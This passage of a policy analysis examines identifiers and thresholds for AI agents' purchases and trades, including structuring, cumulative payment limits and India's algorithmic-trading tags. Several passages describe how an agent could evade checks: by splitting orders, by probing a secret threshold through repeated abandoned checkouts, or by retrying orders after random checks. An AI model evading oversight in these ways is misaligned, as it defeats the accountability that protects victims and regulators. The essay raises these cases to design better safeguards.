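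Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole US market. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of DNA manufacturers, signed an open letter calling for such legislation. Mehta and Hopkins describe voluntary guidance in the UK and a proposed EU law with penalties of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue. They expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) found publicly identifiable screening at only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide.

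Agent identifiers would have the same problem if only some suppliers asked for them. Mehta and Hopkins think national rules could still spread, because foreign suppliers want American customers. They estimate that US buyers make around 30% to 40% of synthetic DNA purchases, and argue that a rule for the US market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders.

### Whether ordinary purchases belong on the list

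*Visibility into AI Agents* suggests that a purchase may merit an identifier simply because it is a purchase. The later paper, *IDs for AI Systems*, proposes that service providers could require IDs for transactions "involving significant sums". Seven people worked on both papers, so this looks more like a change of emphasis than a dispute. The earlier paper also allows for less specific identifiers, while in the later one an ID always refers to a particular instance.

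Every purchase, however small, should arguably carry an identifier. Suppose an attacker hijacks an agent and has it spend eight euros at each of fifty shops. No shop loses enough to investigate, and each sees only its own order. If all fifty orders carry the same identifier, the shops can report them to the deployer as one problem. A rule that required identifiers only for purchases above a hundred euros would miss all fifty orders unless someone added them together.

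But the buyer's bank already sees all fifty payments, and it has the buyer's name, a spending history and a procedure for disputes. For an ordinary card purchase, the agent's identifier mostly duplicates information the bank already has. The losses also fall mainly on the principal, the shop and the bank, which can all set their own limits. Mara can tell her agent to spend no more than 300 euros, and the bank can decline a strange payment without knowing which software sent it.

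The loss of privacy is larger than it first appears. Chan and colleagues compare recording IDs to tracking people across websites with cookies. An agent that showed the same identifier at every shop for months would leave a detailed record of its principal's preferences, which advertisers could use to influence what the agent buys. The number of records could also be very large. Hadfield and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 42% of consumers would let an AI do all their shopping in at least one product category. If ten million people each had an agent make two purchases a week, a type rule would create about a billion traceable records a year, nearly all for ordinary purchases such as socks and train tickets.

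On balance, the narrower position on traceable identifiers is better. Some purchases should still carry one because of the goods involved, whatever their price. If a human buyer would have to show identification to get a certain medicine or chemical, an agent buying it should carry an identifier that leads to an identified person. A shop that only wants to know whether software placed an order could ask for disclosure, which doesn't create a record of the principal.

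### When one task becomes many small steps

Someone could object that rules based on action type apply to single actions, while harm often comes from a whole task. A scam might involve searching for names, writing a script, renting a phone number and placing a call. Most of these steps look harmless, and an agent could hand each one to a different sub-agent.

The objection isn't very damaging for this scam, because the fraudster still has to contact the victim. An identifier on the call gives investigators a place to start working backwards from. The same is true of a DNA order placed after weeks of innocent-looking reading. A type rule doesn't have to recognise a harmful plan as long as the plan requires an action on the list.

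Some harmful tasks never involve an action on the list. An agent could read thousands of public pages to compile a profile of a stranger's home, habits and family, and every step would be a page view or a search. Adding page views to the list would catch the stalker, but it would also mark everything that everyone's agent reads. Chan and colleagues' real-time monitoring would work better here because a deployer that watches the whole session can notice a pattern that no website operator could see. But they acknowledge that a user may combine systems from different deployers, none of which sees enough to be concerned.

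A similar problem can arise within a listed type if a customer divides an order among several suppliers. *Securing Commercial Nucleic Acid Synthesis*, a set of policy recommendations for DNA screening, recommends a database that logs information about orders to help suppliers detect suspicious orders of this kind. Identifiers would make such a database more useful if they let its operator tell that several orders came from one principal. Giving each agent instance its own name wouldn't be enough, since the principal could start a new instance for each supplier.

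### Who decides what type an action is

A rule based on the type of action also needs someone to recognise the type. This is easy when the request to the service identifies it, as when an agent asks a telephone service to place a call or submits an application to a bank. The type is then clear whatever the text contains, so nobody has to read a conversation to apply the rule.

These actions are harder to recognise when the agent uses a browser. The deployer may see the agent click a button labelled "Continue", which could open the next page or commit Mara to a purchase. Software would have to interpret the page to tell the difference, and even a fairly accurate classifier could mark the wrong requests. At the checkout rate that HUMAN Security recorded, about 190 of every 10,000 agent requests reach a checkout. A classifier that recognised all of those but wrongly flagged 2% of the other 9,810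 would attach about 196 unnecessary identifiers, more than half of the total it attached.

The shop knows which button places the order because it built the page. Service providers generally see only their own part of an agent's activity, but they understand that part well. They can also apply the rule to agents that people run on their own computers, which have no deployer to classify their actions. Banks and DNA suppliers already check customers, so asking for an agent's identifier would extend an existing process.

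Service providers may not realise that a customer is an agent, and they may prefer not to ask. Hadfield and colleagues propose that the other party to a transaction should decide how much to verify, depending on the risk, and should be free to ignore identity entirely. That is sensible for a clothing shop, which mostly risks its own money, but much less so for a DNA supplier, whose decision to ignore identity could endanger people outside the transaction. The law has to set the minimum level of verification for actions that threaten such people.

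The deployer is better placed to judge an action when its meaning depends on what came before it. An email company can see that Mara's agent is writing to the guesthouse, but it may not know whether she has stayed there before or met the owner at last year's conference. If her agent has access to her old messages, the deployer's software could check them for earlier contact and attach an identifier only if it finds none. This means more automated reading of private correspondence, although Chan and colleagues note that real-time monitoring doesn't require the deployer to store what it reads.

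For most listed actions, the service provider and the deployer could divide the work. The service provider would state in its interface which requests need an identifier, such as "open account" or "place call", and the deployer would attach one whenever the agent made such a request. The deployer wouldn't have to guess what a button does, and Mara's other activity that day could stay hidden from the service provider. Transfers of sensitive information don't fit this arrangement so easily. The same upload button accepts a holiday photo and a passport scan, so someone has to look at the file, and the deployer can do that before the agent uploads it.

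## Actions that need an identifier only above a certain size

Some actions, such as renting AI chips, are worrying only on a large scale. A rule based on the type of action would have to cover all of them or none, whereas a threshold can require identifiers for the large cases and exempt most people.

Whoever writes the rule has to choose the size threshold and its unit, the period over which to count actions, whose actions to add together, and what to ask of agents that stay below the threshold.

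### What to measure and what to add up

A threshold set in money suits purchases, because the buyer usually can't lose much more than the price. A rate suits actions that do harm through volume, such as requests to a small website. Chan and colleagues suggest slowing down payments from agents without an ID, which is in effect a rate threshold, because an agent that stays at the lower speed never needs an ID. A count suits scarce goods. An agent that buys forty tickets to a small concert at €5 each has spent only €200, but there may be no seats left for anyone else. Rules for share trading use order rates, and rules for AI training use totals of computing operations.

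The period over which spending is added up matters as much as the amount. An agent that spends $40 a day on office supplies never passes a limit of $500 per payment or per day, but it passes a limit of $500 per year within two weeks. A long period catches people who split their spending into small payments over time, but it also catches regular customers and requires someone to keep records for the whole period.

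Mara's deployer also has to decide whose payments to count together. It could add up the payments of one instance, of all her instances, or of everyone who uses the same card. If it counts each instance separately, fifteen sub-agents can each spend $499 without an identifier. If it counts a company with 200 employees as one principal, the total may pass $500 every morning, so passing it would no longer be a sign of risk.

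An agent below the threshold might have to show nothing, disclose that it is an AI, or carry a string that links its payments to each other without being traceable to a person. A threshold that adds payments together can't work without something like this string.

### A simple formula for the line

Suppose an identifier costs *c* per transaction, which covers attaching, checking and storing it, plus an allowance for the buyer's loss of privacy. A transaction worth *v* goes wrong with probability *q*, and when it does, someone loses all of *v*. The identifier prevents a share *r* of that loss, for example because the deployer stops the agent sooner or the victim recovers the money.

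The expected loss on the transaction is *q* × *v*, and the identifier saves *r* × *q* × *v* of it. The saving exceeds the cost when

*v* > *c* / (*r* × *q*)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *c* is $0.20, *q* is 0.001 (one transaction in a thousand) and *r* is 0.4. The line is then 0.20 / (0.001 × 0.4), or $500. A $500 payment has an expected loss of 50 cents, and the identifier costs 20 cents and prevents 20 cents of that loss.

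The threshold depends heavily on the inputs. If software cuts the cost of an identifier to two cents, the threshold falls to $50. If the bank already knows the buyer, so that an identifier prevents only 2% of losses, it rises to $10,000. Gift card purchases might go wrong ten times as often as others, because a thief can use the cards almost like cash, and this would lower their threshold to $50. A single threshold for all purchases would therefore be too low for some and too high for others.

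The formula fails when harm doesn't grow with price. Suppose, again only for illustration, that an order for synthetic DNA costs $90 and that one such order in ten million leads to harm worth $1 billion. The expected harm is $100 per order, so a 20-cent identifier that prevents 40% of it saves $40, whatever the order's price. If the fixed harm is large enough to justify an identifier on one order, it justifies one on every order, and the rule then depends on the type of action rather than its size.

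The formula can also fail for small frauds. A thief may test a stolen card with a one-dollar purchase before spending much more, so the amount of that purchase is a poor measure of what the victim could lose.

Treating *q* as fixed is also a problem, because once people know the line is at $500, those with something to hide have a reason to move below it. Payments of $450 then become riskier than before the rule existed.

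### Splitting one purchase into fifteen

If an attacker hijacks an agent and tells it to buy $6,000 of gift cards, a single order would need an identifier, but fifteen orders of $400 would not. People who study money laundering call this structuring or smurfing.

The fifteen $400 orders all come from one instruction, so if one is fraudulent, they all are. A single identifier for the whole series would cost perhaps 20 cents and save $2.40, even at the ordinary fraud rate. A separate identifier on each order would cost 20 cents and save only 16, so each order seems to deserve its exemption when considered alone.

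Some purchases can't be split. Mara's agent can't buy a third of a plane ticket, but it can buy gift cards, currency, chemicals and computing time in any quantity.

Splitting payments takes work. *Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2023) describes a money launderer who weighs both the expected punishment and the trouble of dividing a large sum and managing the pieces. More elaborate schemes need a network of recruits to make the deposits. The launderer therefore has a reason to keep each payment just below the threshold, which minimizes the number of payments. *How Strong Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations in Practice?* (Nershi, 2020) makes a similar argument about cryptocurrency traders facing a $1,000 threshold. Ten trades of $100 are inconvenient and a trade of $999 looks suspicious, so a shrewd trader might choose about $950.

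An agent can split a purchase into small orders with little of the inconvenience a person would face. Once it has the payment details, it can place fifteen orders, or 1,500, with roughly the same instruction as one. Fees and failed orders are still a drawback, but an agent has much less reason than a person to keep each payment just below the threshold. Investigators who look for a cluster of payments at $450 could therefore miss an agent that spends $4 at a time. *FinVault* (2026), a safety benchmark for financial agents, already counts it as a failure if an agent splits a large remittance to avoid a reporting threshold.

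An agent might also split a purchase without any criminal purpose. If its instructions are to finish quickly, and orders above $500 take longer because of the identifier check, several small orders may be the fastest route. Wolters Kluwer's *"Structuring" and your obligations with respect to structuring* quotes the US legal definition, which covers transactions made "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements. If Mara never asked for the split and her agent was only trying to save time, it is hard to say who had that purpose, which makes a rule based on intent awkward to apply. A cumulative threshold avoids the question because it depends only on the total.

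### Evidence that people stay below a known line

The best measurements come from cryptocurrency exchanges, which publish the size and time of every trade. For *How strong are international standards in practice?*, Nershi (2025) collected 150 million trades from 66 exchanges between July and early September 2020 and analysed the 22 exchanges with enough suitable data. At the time, countries were introducing an international standard that required exchanges to check a customer's identity for trades of at least 1,000 dollars or euros.

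Nershi sorted the trades into $10 bins and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the $100 just below the threshold. The curve estimates how many trades would normally fall in that range. If the actual number is much higher, traders have probably shrunk their trades to stay under the threshold. Economists call such a cluster bunching.

Exchanges that checked only larger trades showed significant bunching for Bitcoin traded into dollars, euros and yen, and for Ethereum traded into dollars and euros but not yen. Exchanges that checked everyone, and exchanges with no duty to check anyone, showed no significant bunching just below 1,000. This comparison is the study's most persuasive evidence, because a general preference for amounts such as $950 should have caused bunching on all three kinds of exchange.

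Most of the significant estimates of the effect lie between two and three, and the one for Bitcoin into yen is about eight. Nershi describes these as multiples of the expected number of trades, but the formula in the article divides the excess by the average count in a single bin, and the range has ten bins. On that formula, an estimate of three means about 30% more trades than expected across the range, and an estimate of eight about 80% more. For one group of Bitcoin trades, the excess still came to $246.8 million in about two months.

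The British Virgin Islands introduced the $1,000 rule on 10 July 2020, partway through the data collection. Nershi compared exchanges there with unregulated exchanges before and after that date, counting only trades within $250 of the threshold. Relative to the unregulated exchanges, the share of trades between $990 and $1,000 rose by 7.6 percentage points for Bitcoin and 3.4 points for Ethereum. If trades were spread evenly, each $10 range would contain 2% of them. The comparison includes only about nine days of data from before the rule, and Nershi treats it as supporting evidence rather than proof.

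None of this shows that any particular trader was a criminal, and some may just have wanted privacy. But the inconvenience was strikingly small. A customer had to provide identity documents and some basic information once, and could then trade any amount without further checks. Agents' principals could well react the same way to an identifier that requires almost no effort from them.

Jensen and colleagues looked for the same pattern at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients, whose alert thresholds were confidential. They examined about 300,000 transactions of two types from 2019 and found no sign that customers were keeping below the thresholds. The bank later abandoned one threshold, and transactions just before the change and a year later did not differ significantly in size. In simulations, the method could detect structuring when it affected 0.5% of transactions, but at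 0.1% it missed structuring in the less common type, so the study could have missed a small amount.

The two studies are consistent with the idea that people can deliberately stay below a threshold only if they know what it is. They don't prove it, because cryptocurrency traders and the customers of a Danish bank differ in many other ways. Still, they may be a reason for shops to keep their identifier thresholds secret.

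Keeping the threshold secret would be difficult with agents. A bank's alert is silent, so the customer never learns which transfer set it off, but an agent asked for an identifier learns that it has crossed the threshold. An agent could fill a basket, go to the checkout, see whether the shop asks for an identifier, and leave. By halving the range each time, it could locate a threshold anywhere between zero and $10,000 to within $10 in ten attempts. The threshold could stay secret only if the deployer or bank recorded the identifier without telling the agent.

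### How payments law adds things up

Legislators have been drawing lines through payments for more than fifty years, and they have made different choices about what to count.

| Rule | Line | What counts towards it | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US currency transaction report | More than $10,000 in cash | One person's related cash transactions in a day | The bank sends a report to the government |
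| FATF Recommendation 16, as revised in 2025 | More than $1,000 or €1,000 | A cross-border payment between people | The sender's bank includes a name, address and date of birth |
| EU low-value exemption | €30 per payment, and €100 or five payments in total | Online payments since the payer last authenticated | The payer has to authenticate again |
| UK low-value exemption | £25 per payment, and £85 or five payments in total | The same | The same |

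The US rule on reporting cash transactions combines a short counting period with a ban on evading reports. *Structured Cash Deposits and Criminal Tax Exposure Under Federal Law* explains that banks must add up a day's cash transactions when they know the same person is involved. A customer who deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday stays below the daily reporting threshold, but commits a crime if the purpose was to avoid a report. The legal definition of this crime, called structuring, covers any amount, any number of banks and any number of days. Congress added the ban in 1986, after criminals had begun to split their deposits.

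Even a threshold on the daily total causes problems. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), notes that the Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. The number of reports has grown by about 62% since the 2002 fiscal year. Some institutions GAO interviewed found the rules for adding up related transactions unclear, and some law enforcement agencies said that large combined reports on unrelated people didn't help them. A rule that grouped all of a company's agents together would probably produce equally useless identifiers.

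There has been steady pressure to raise such thresholds. An amendment to the House Financial Services Committee's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026) would raise the $10,000 threshold to $30,000 and update it every five years. In July, members of both parties were still pressing for an increase (Roland, 2026). US officials had earlier told money transfer businesses in parts of California and Texas to report cash-backed remittances of $200 or more. Six months later they raised the threshold to $1,000 to reduce the burden on legitimate businesses, according to *FinCEN Expands Southwest Border GTO, Raises Reporting Threshold*. On 9 November 2026, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew plans to lower the threshold for keeping and passing on information about some cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border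 Transfer Proposal*.

Complaints about these rules are mostly about *c* in the formula. A form that bank staff must complete costs far more than a string that software attaches automatically, which is a reason to set the threshold for agents below $10,000. But automation doesn't remove the harm to privacy or help anyone read the records. GAO recommends reducing the number of reports that nobody uses. An identifier that nobody looks up has an *r* of zero, however easy it was to attach. Software costs can also change much faster than prices in general, so a threshold for agents should have a review date.

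The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), whose standards against money laundering most countries follow, sets requirements based on both the size and the type of payment. Its revised Recommendation 16 (FATF, 2025) specifies the information that must accompany cross-border payments between people above $1,000 or €1,000. Card purchases of goods and services remain exempt from the full requirements, whatever their size. Countries have until the end of 2030 to apply the changes. FATF (2026) consulted over the summer on draft guidance, including how the standard applies to digital wallets and mobile money.

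If lawmakers copied that structure for agents, Mara's agent could buy her plane ticket by card without an identifier, but a transfer of the same amount to a stranger abroad might need one. That fits the case against marking ordinary card purchases, but it would also leave the $6,000 of gift cards unmarked, because they are goods bought by card too. A workable rule would probably have to exclude gift cards from the exemption.

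European payment rules come closest to a proper cumulative threshold. Banks must normally apply strong customer authentication, in which the payer proves their identity in two independent ways, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets a bank skip this for an online payment of up to €30. The exemption stops once earlier payments since the last authentication total more than €100 or number more than five, depending on which measure the bank uses. The FCA's *Article 16 Low-value transactions* has the same structure for the UK, with limits in pounds. EBA's *Currency conversion of the EUR thresholds contained in the RTS* sets out a separate EU limit of €50 per contactless payment, also with a cumulative cap.

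A thief with stolen card details can therefore make a few small payments but can't empty the account €30 at a time. On a literal reading of the €100 limit, a fourth payment of €30 is still exempt because the earlier ones total €90, but a fifth is not, because by then they total €120.

This design suits agents well because it doesn't require proof of intent to evade, and it doesn't punish the customer for exceeding the limit. Once the payer authenticates, the count resets to zero and the small payments can continue.

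The question of whose payments to add together also arose here. In *Application of the Low Value Transaction Limits*, a bank asked the European Banking Authority whether the limits applied to a whole account or to each person authorised to use it. It also asked whether to count card payments and transfers together, and whether one person's cards shared a limit. Agents would raise more such questions, since Mara might have three agents from two deployers, each agent with sub-agents and some with their own virtual cards.

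### Adding up payments without naming the payer

A cumulative threshold of $500 a month would catch the gift cards at the second order, when the total reached $800. But if small payments are completely anonymous, no one can tell that both orders came from the same principal. A cumulative threshold therefore needs some kind of identifier on payments below it, even though it was meant to avoid identifying people.

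Below the threshold, an identifier has to show that two payments come from the same source, but it doesn't have to be traceable to a name. An agent could give a shop a random string that stays the same for a month, and the shop could ask for a traceable identifier only when payments under that string total more than $500. The shop would still have a month's record of what someone bought. Changing the string more often would reveal less, but it would also make it easier to split a large payment into smaller ones that stay under the threshold.

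Spreading the orders across fifteen retailers defeats this arrangement. The retailers could all use the same identifier for each shopper, but then they could also combine their records of everyone else's shopping.

It makes more sense for the bank or the deployer to keep the total. The EU exemption already works this way, since the bank counts payments on an account it knows and the shops need no new information. A principal with several deployers and several banks could still split a large sum between them, but this takes more effort than starting another sub-agent, particularly because banks check new customers' identities.

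Nershi suggests a different remedy for bunching, which is to check transactions at random, with a higher probability for larger ones. Suppose a payment of *v* dollars has a *v*/500 chance of needing an identifier, and payments of $500 or more always need one. Each $400 order then has an 80% chance of needing an identifier, and the chance that none of the fifteen does is 0.2<sup>15</sup>, or about three in a hundred billion. Splitting the $6,000 further, into 600 payments of $10, hardly helps. Each payment has only a 2% chance of needing an identifier, but the chance that none does is still about five in a million.

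Random checks help privacy because the shop doesn't have to remember earlier payments, but an agent can abandon the order when the shop asks for an identifier, then try again. At an 80% chance of a check, it would need five attempts on average for each unmarked $400 order, or about 75 attempts for all fifteen. Software would keep trying after a person might have given up. To prevent this, the shop has to recognise an agent that has just refused a check, which means linking one request to the next and brings back the privacy problem. Random checks should work better at an exchange or bank, where every customer has an account and a refusal goes on record.

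### Machine payments of less than a cent

Some agents will make payments so small that they would fall below any threshold for individual payments. In June 2026 Mastercard launched Agent Pay for Machines, a service for automatic payments between software systems, with some payments worth only fractions of a cent. Biometric Update's *Mastercard's AP4M enables small agentic payments at machine speed and scale* reports that companies including Cloudflare, Coinbase and Stripe have adopted it. An agent might use such payments to buy single database lookups or a few seconds of computing. Mastercard, which has a commercial interest in the service, expects "very high volumes, very small values".

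An agent that pays a tenth of a cent every second spends $86.40 a day. Its payments reach $500 in total in less than six days, after half a million of them. Giving each payment its own identifier would make no sense if identifiers cost 20 cents each. Even if an identifier cost only a thousandth of a cent, the formula would set the threshold at 2.5 cents, which is 25 times the size of the payment.

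Whether a limit applies to the total value or the number of payments also matters far more here than for ordinary shopping. Suppose a bank applied the EU's low-value limits to a stream like this one, with payments of a tenth of a euro cent. If it used the €100 limit, the principal would have to authenticate again after roughly 100,000 payments, or a little more than a day. If it counted payments instead, the principal would have to authenticate every few seconds, making the service unusable.

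It is better to attach an identifier to the permission to spend than to each payment. Mastercard's service gives agents credentials, and organisations can set spending limits that the software enforces. A rule could require a traceable identifier whenever a credential's limit exceeds $500, however small the individual payments are. The principal sets the limit before the first payment, so the agent can't avoid the rule by splitting payments, and one identifier covers all of them. The principal could still get around the rule by asking for fifteen credentials with limits of $400 each. To prevent this, the issuer would have to add up the limits for each principal, which should be easier than adding up millions of payments at different shops.

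A spending limit controls only how much money an agent can lose. At a tenth of a cent per lookup, $50 buys 50,000 entries from a database of home addresses, and the people at those addresses bear the harm. For a purchase like that, the seller would do better to base its identifier threshold on the number of people looked up than on the price.

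## Automated share trading, where orders already carry identifiers

India's rules for automated share trading combine a type rule with a threshold rule. Every order that an investor's program sends through a broker's API carries a tag, whatever its size. Investors must register a program they wrote themselves only if it sends more than ten orders a second.

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's securities regulator, set out the framework in *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular issued that February. Private investors were already automating their trades with spreadsheet macros, scripts that operated a broker's website and, more recently, brokers' APIs. But the regulator had not made clear what they could do, according to *Explaining the latest SEBI algo trading regulations* (2025), a guide from the Indian broker Zerodha.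 The rules apply to any program that places orders automatically, so they cover an AI agent as well as a short script that buys when an index passes 20,000.

### One order from client to exchange

Suppose Rohan, an engineer in Pune, writes a program that buys a company's shares when their price falls by 3% in a day. He runs it on his own computer, and it sends a few orders a week.

Each trading day, Rohan logs in to his broker with two-factor authentication. When the price falls, his program uses his API key to send the broker an order for 50 shares. The broker checks that the request came from a fixed network address Rohan has registered. If it came from anywhere else, the broker rejects it, according to *What are the new SEBI rules for retail algo trading* (2026) by FYERS, another broker. The broker also counts the orders Rohan's program has sent in that second and runs its usual risk checks.

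The broker then tags the order. Orders on the National Stock Exchange (NSE) carry a 15-digit code. The first twelve digits show how the order reached the exchange, and the thirteenth shows whether it is algorithmic. NSE's *Corrigendum to "Safer participation of Retail investors in Algorithmic trading"* (2025) assigns 444444444444 as the first twelve digits for orders that clients send through a broker's API, and requires the thirteenth to mark them as algorithmic. A separate field holds an algorithm ID. Because Rohan hasn't had to register his program, the broker enters a generic ID that other small investors' programs share.

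Under NSE's *Pre-Trade risk controls* (2025), the exchange rejects any order that has an algorithmic flag but no algorithm ID, or the reverse. It also sends brokers a daily file of mismatches. NSE fines brokers 10,000 rupees (about $110) a day for missing or wrong tags, rising to 50,000 rupees after five instances.

Rohan's tag is little more than machine-readable disclosure. His order is traceable because the broker knows whose key and address the program used.

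The exchange's check can also miss mislabelled orders because it compares two entries that both come from the broker. An algorithmic order flagged as manual, with no algorithm ID, would pass. SEBI tells exchanges to inspect whether brokers can distinguish algorithmic orders from others. These inspections are slower than an automatic check but can catch a broker whose labels are consistently wrong.

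### The route decides the type

NSE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explains that every order a client sends through an API counts as algorithmic. This rule is easy to apply because nobody has to work out whether a program or a person made the decision.

The rules can also affect people who place orders by hand in a charting app, if the app passes those orders to a broker's API, according to *Will buy/sell orders via TradingView, GoCharting and other apps stop working*, a question-and-answer page for traders.

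AI agents are more likely to expose the opposite error, in which an automated order is labelled as manual. Orders from a broker's ordinary website carry the digits 111111111111 and are always flagged as non-algorithmic, because the exchange expects people to enter them by hand. If an AI agent opened the website in a browser and clicked "Buy", its order would get the same flag. Yet NSE's definition of automated trading includes software that generates orders "without the necessity of manual entry", which describes the agent well. Some investors were scripting brokers' websites before SEBI acted, and a browser agent lets people do the same without writing a script.

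### What the threshold exempts

Zerodha's *A comprehensive overview of NSE's circular on the new retail algo trading* (2025) compares the requirements for different kinds of algorithm. The table combines these requirements with NSE's later rules on where each algorithm runs.

| Who supplies the algorithm | Orders per second | Registration with the exchange | Algorithm ID | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
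| The client | Up to 10 | No | Generic | At the client's fixed address |
| The client | More than 10 | Yes | Unique | At the client's fixed address |
| The broker | Any | Yes | Unique | On the broker's servers |
| An outside provider | Any | Yes | Unique, and valid at several brokers | On the broker's servers |

Brokers must monitor the order rate in real time and reject orders above the threshold unless they come from a registered algorithm, according to Finsec Law Advisors' *NSE Releases Implementation Standards for Retail Participation in Algorithmic Trading*. Exchanges can change the threshold after notifying the market, according to Groww's *NSE issues new compliance norms for retail algo trading*.

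The threshold of ten orders a second is high for an individual. A program running at that rate would send 36,000 orders an hour, whereas Zerodha caps its customers at 3,000 a day and says very few reach that. Most people who write their own programs will therefore probably never have to register one. The threshold also doesn't depend on an order's value, so a single enormous order falls below it, and the broker's risk checks have to catch that.

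Clients can use the exemption only for their own trading. They can share a registered program with a spouse, dependent children and dependent parents, but not with other investors. An algorithm that a broker or provider offers to customers needs registration even if it sends only one order a week. This makes sense because if 500 customers run the same strategy and each sends one order a second, the market receives 500 orders a second, all triggered by the same signal. A threshold for AI agents that counted each user separately would miss the same risk, since a deployer's instances may all run on one model and make the same mistake together.

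NSE's standards partly prevent clients from splitting their orders to stay below the threshold. A client can hold several API keys, but Zerodha told a reader that only one key per user can run an unregistered algorithm. Someone with accounts at three brokers could apparently still send 30 orders a second, because each broker counts only the orders it receives. One of Zerodha's readers described running programs at two brokers from the same laptop.

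### Who is responsible, and who can stop an algorithm

SEBI regulates algorithm providers indirectly, by making the broker the legal principal and the provider its agent (in the legal sense, not an AI agent). The broker must handle customers' complaints and can work only with providers that an exchange has vetted. Zerodha describes brokers as fully liable for all orders, including those from clients' own programs. But NSE holds clients responsible for the profits and losses of their own trading logic, so Rohan can't blame his broker for a bad strategy.

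The fixed network address helps the broker recognise who is using an account. Zerodha explains that SEBI wanted to stop unregistered money managers from trading for many people with shared passwords. Clients can change their address at most once a calendar week and share it only within a family, according to Finsec Law Advisors. But FYERS tells customers they can get a fixed address from a cloud company or a VPN service, which routes their traffic through another computer. A thief who had taken over Rohan's computer would also be using the right address, so the address is weak evidence of who sent an order.

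Exchanges must be able to halt all orders that carry a particular algorithm ID. Since a provider's algorithm has the same ID at every broker, an exchange can stop a faulty one everywhere without finding out who is using it. The ID identifies a strategy rather than an instance, so the halt also stops copies that are working properly. Halting the generic ID would presumably stop many unrelated programs, so if only Rohan's program misbehaved, it would make more sense for his broker to block his key.

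Some uses of the tags don't involve tracing anyone. Indian exchanges penalise brokers whose algorithms place a great many orders for each trade they complete, under rules that SEBI's *Revision of Order-to-Trade Ratio (OTR) framework* (2026) updated from April 2026. To apply such a penalty, an exchange has to know which orders are algorithmic and which broker sent them, but not the investor's name.

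### Registering an algorithm again when its logic changes

Brokers need the exchange's approval for any change to an approved algorithm. SEBI is stricter about "black box" algorithms, whose logic the user doesn't know and can't replicate. A provider that offers one must register as a research analyst and keep a detailed research report on it. If the logic changes, the provider must register the algorithm as a new one and write a new report.

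This keeps the ID useful as evidence. If a provider could rewrite a strategy completely under its old ID, an investigator looking up the ID a year later would find a description of different software. But it also delays changes. One of Zerodha's readers asked whether he could change his strategy 20 times a day while he was learning. He would need approval each time if he were above the threshold, though below it he has no registration to update.

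### Delays and early problems

SEBI planned to apply the rules from 1 August 2025, then moved the date to 1 October. By late September, most brokers needed more time to change their systems. SEBI (2025) therefore let brokers that were ready start in October and set 1 April 2026 as the start date for all brokers. Brokers that missed interim deadlines for registering products and joining a test session could not take on new retail clients for API trading from 5 January 2026.

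Several of Zerodha's readers complained that home internet providers wouldn't sell them a fixed IP address, and one thought that moving to a cloud server was excessive for a small trader. Some trading apps send orders from their own servers, and those orders fail unless the broker has approved the servers' addresses, which the customer can do nothing about.

The framework was still in place in November 2026, when NSE (2026) last updated its page on algorithm providers. Neither SEBI nor NSE seems to have published figures on how many orders carry the wrong tag or how often an exchange has halted an algorithm. India's experience shows that a large market can tag orders this way, but not yet that the tags reduce harm.

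### How Europe and the United States differ

MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, contains a type rule. Trading venues must require their members to flag algorithmic orders and identify the algorithm behind each one, however small the order. *RTS 6* (2015), a draft of one of the law's technical standards, explains that a firm can't withdraw the right orders in an emergency unless it always knows which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for them. Another draft, *RTS 7* (2015), covers clients who pass their market access on to others, and says the firm that provides the access should be able to tell those users' orders apart. A deployer whose agents create sub-agents would similarly have to tell the sub-agents' actions apart.

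The US large-trader rule applies to people and firms that trade above a threshold, whether or not they use algorithms. Under the thresholds the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2011, a large trader is someone whose trades reach 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a calendar month. The trader registers with the SEC, receives an identification number and gives it to every broker it uses. The thresholds cover all the accounts a trader controls, so a trader can't stay below them by spreading trades across several brokers. This closes the gap in India's threshold, but it relies on traders to add up their own trades and register.

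### What would work for AI agents

The division between a tag and a registration would suit AI agents well. A service provider could ask for a simple tag on every API request and ask for registration only from agents that exceed a certain request rate. It could also copy India's distinction between software people write for themselves and software a company supplies to thousands of customers.

These rules are enforceable because investors can't reach an exchange without a broker. In the US, the SEC applies its market access rule to every order that goes through a broker with access to an exchange, and FINRA, in *Market Access Rule*, expects brokers that lend their access to clients to keep direct and exclusive control over the financial checks. Investors also can't avoid the rules by switching exchanges. Zerodha told a reader that he would still need a fixed address to trade on BSE, a rival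 Indian exchange, because the requirement comes from SEBI, the market regulator.

Shops and websites have nothing like this. If one shop requires an identifier, Mara's agent can buy from another, perhaps in another country. Payments are the closest equivalent, because most of them go through a bank or card company.

The fixed address would be even less useful for agents than for traders. Many agents send requests from their deployer's servers, so thousands of principals can share one address, which would identify the deployer at best.

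Registering an agent's logic would be harder still. A trading agent built on a language model would almost certainly count as a black box under SEBI's definition. Its behaviour can change when the deployer updates the model, the principal rewords an instruction, or the agent reads a misleading news story. If every such change required a new registration, the agent could hardly ever trade, but without new registrations the original would soon be inaccurate. It would be better to register what stays the same, such as the responsible person and the limits on what the agent can do, and to halt the agent when it misbehaves.

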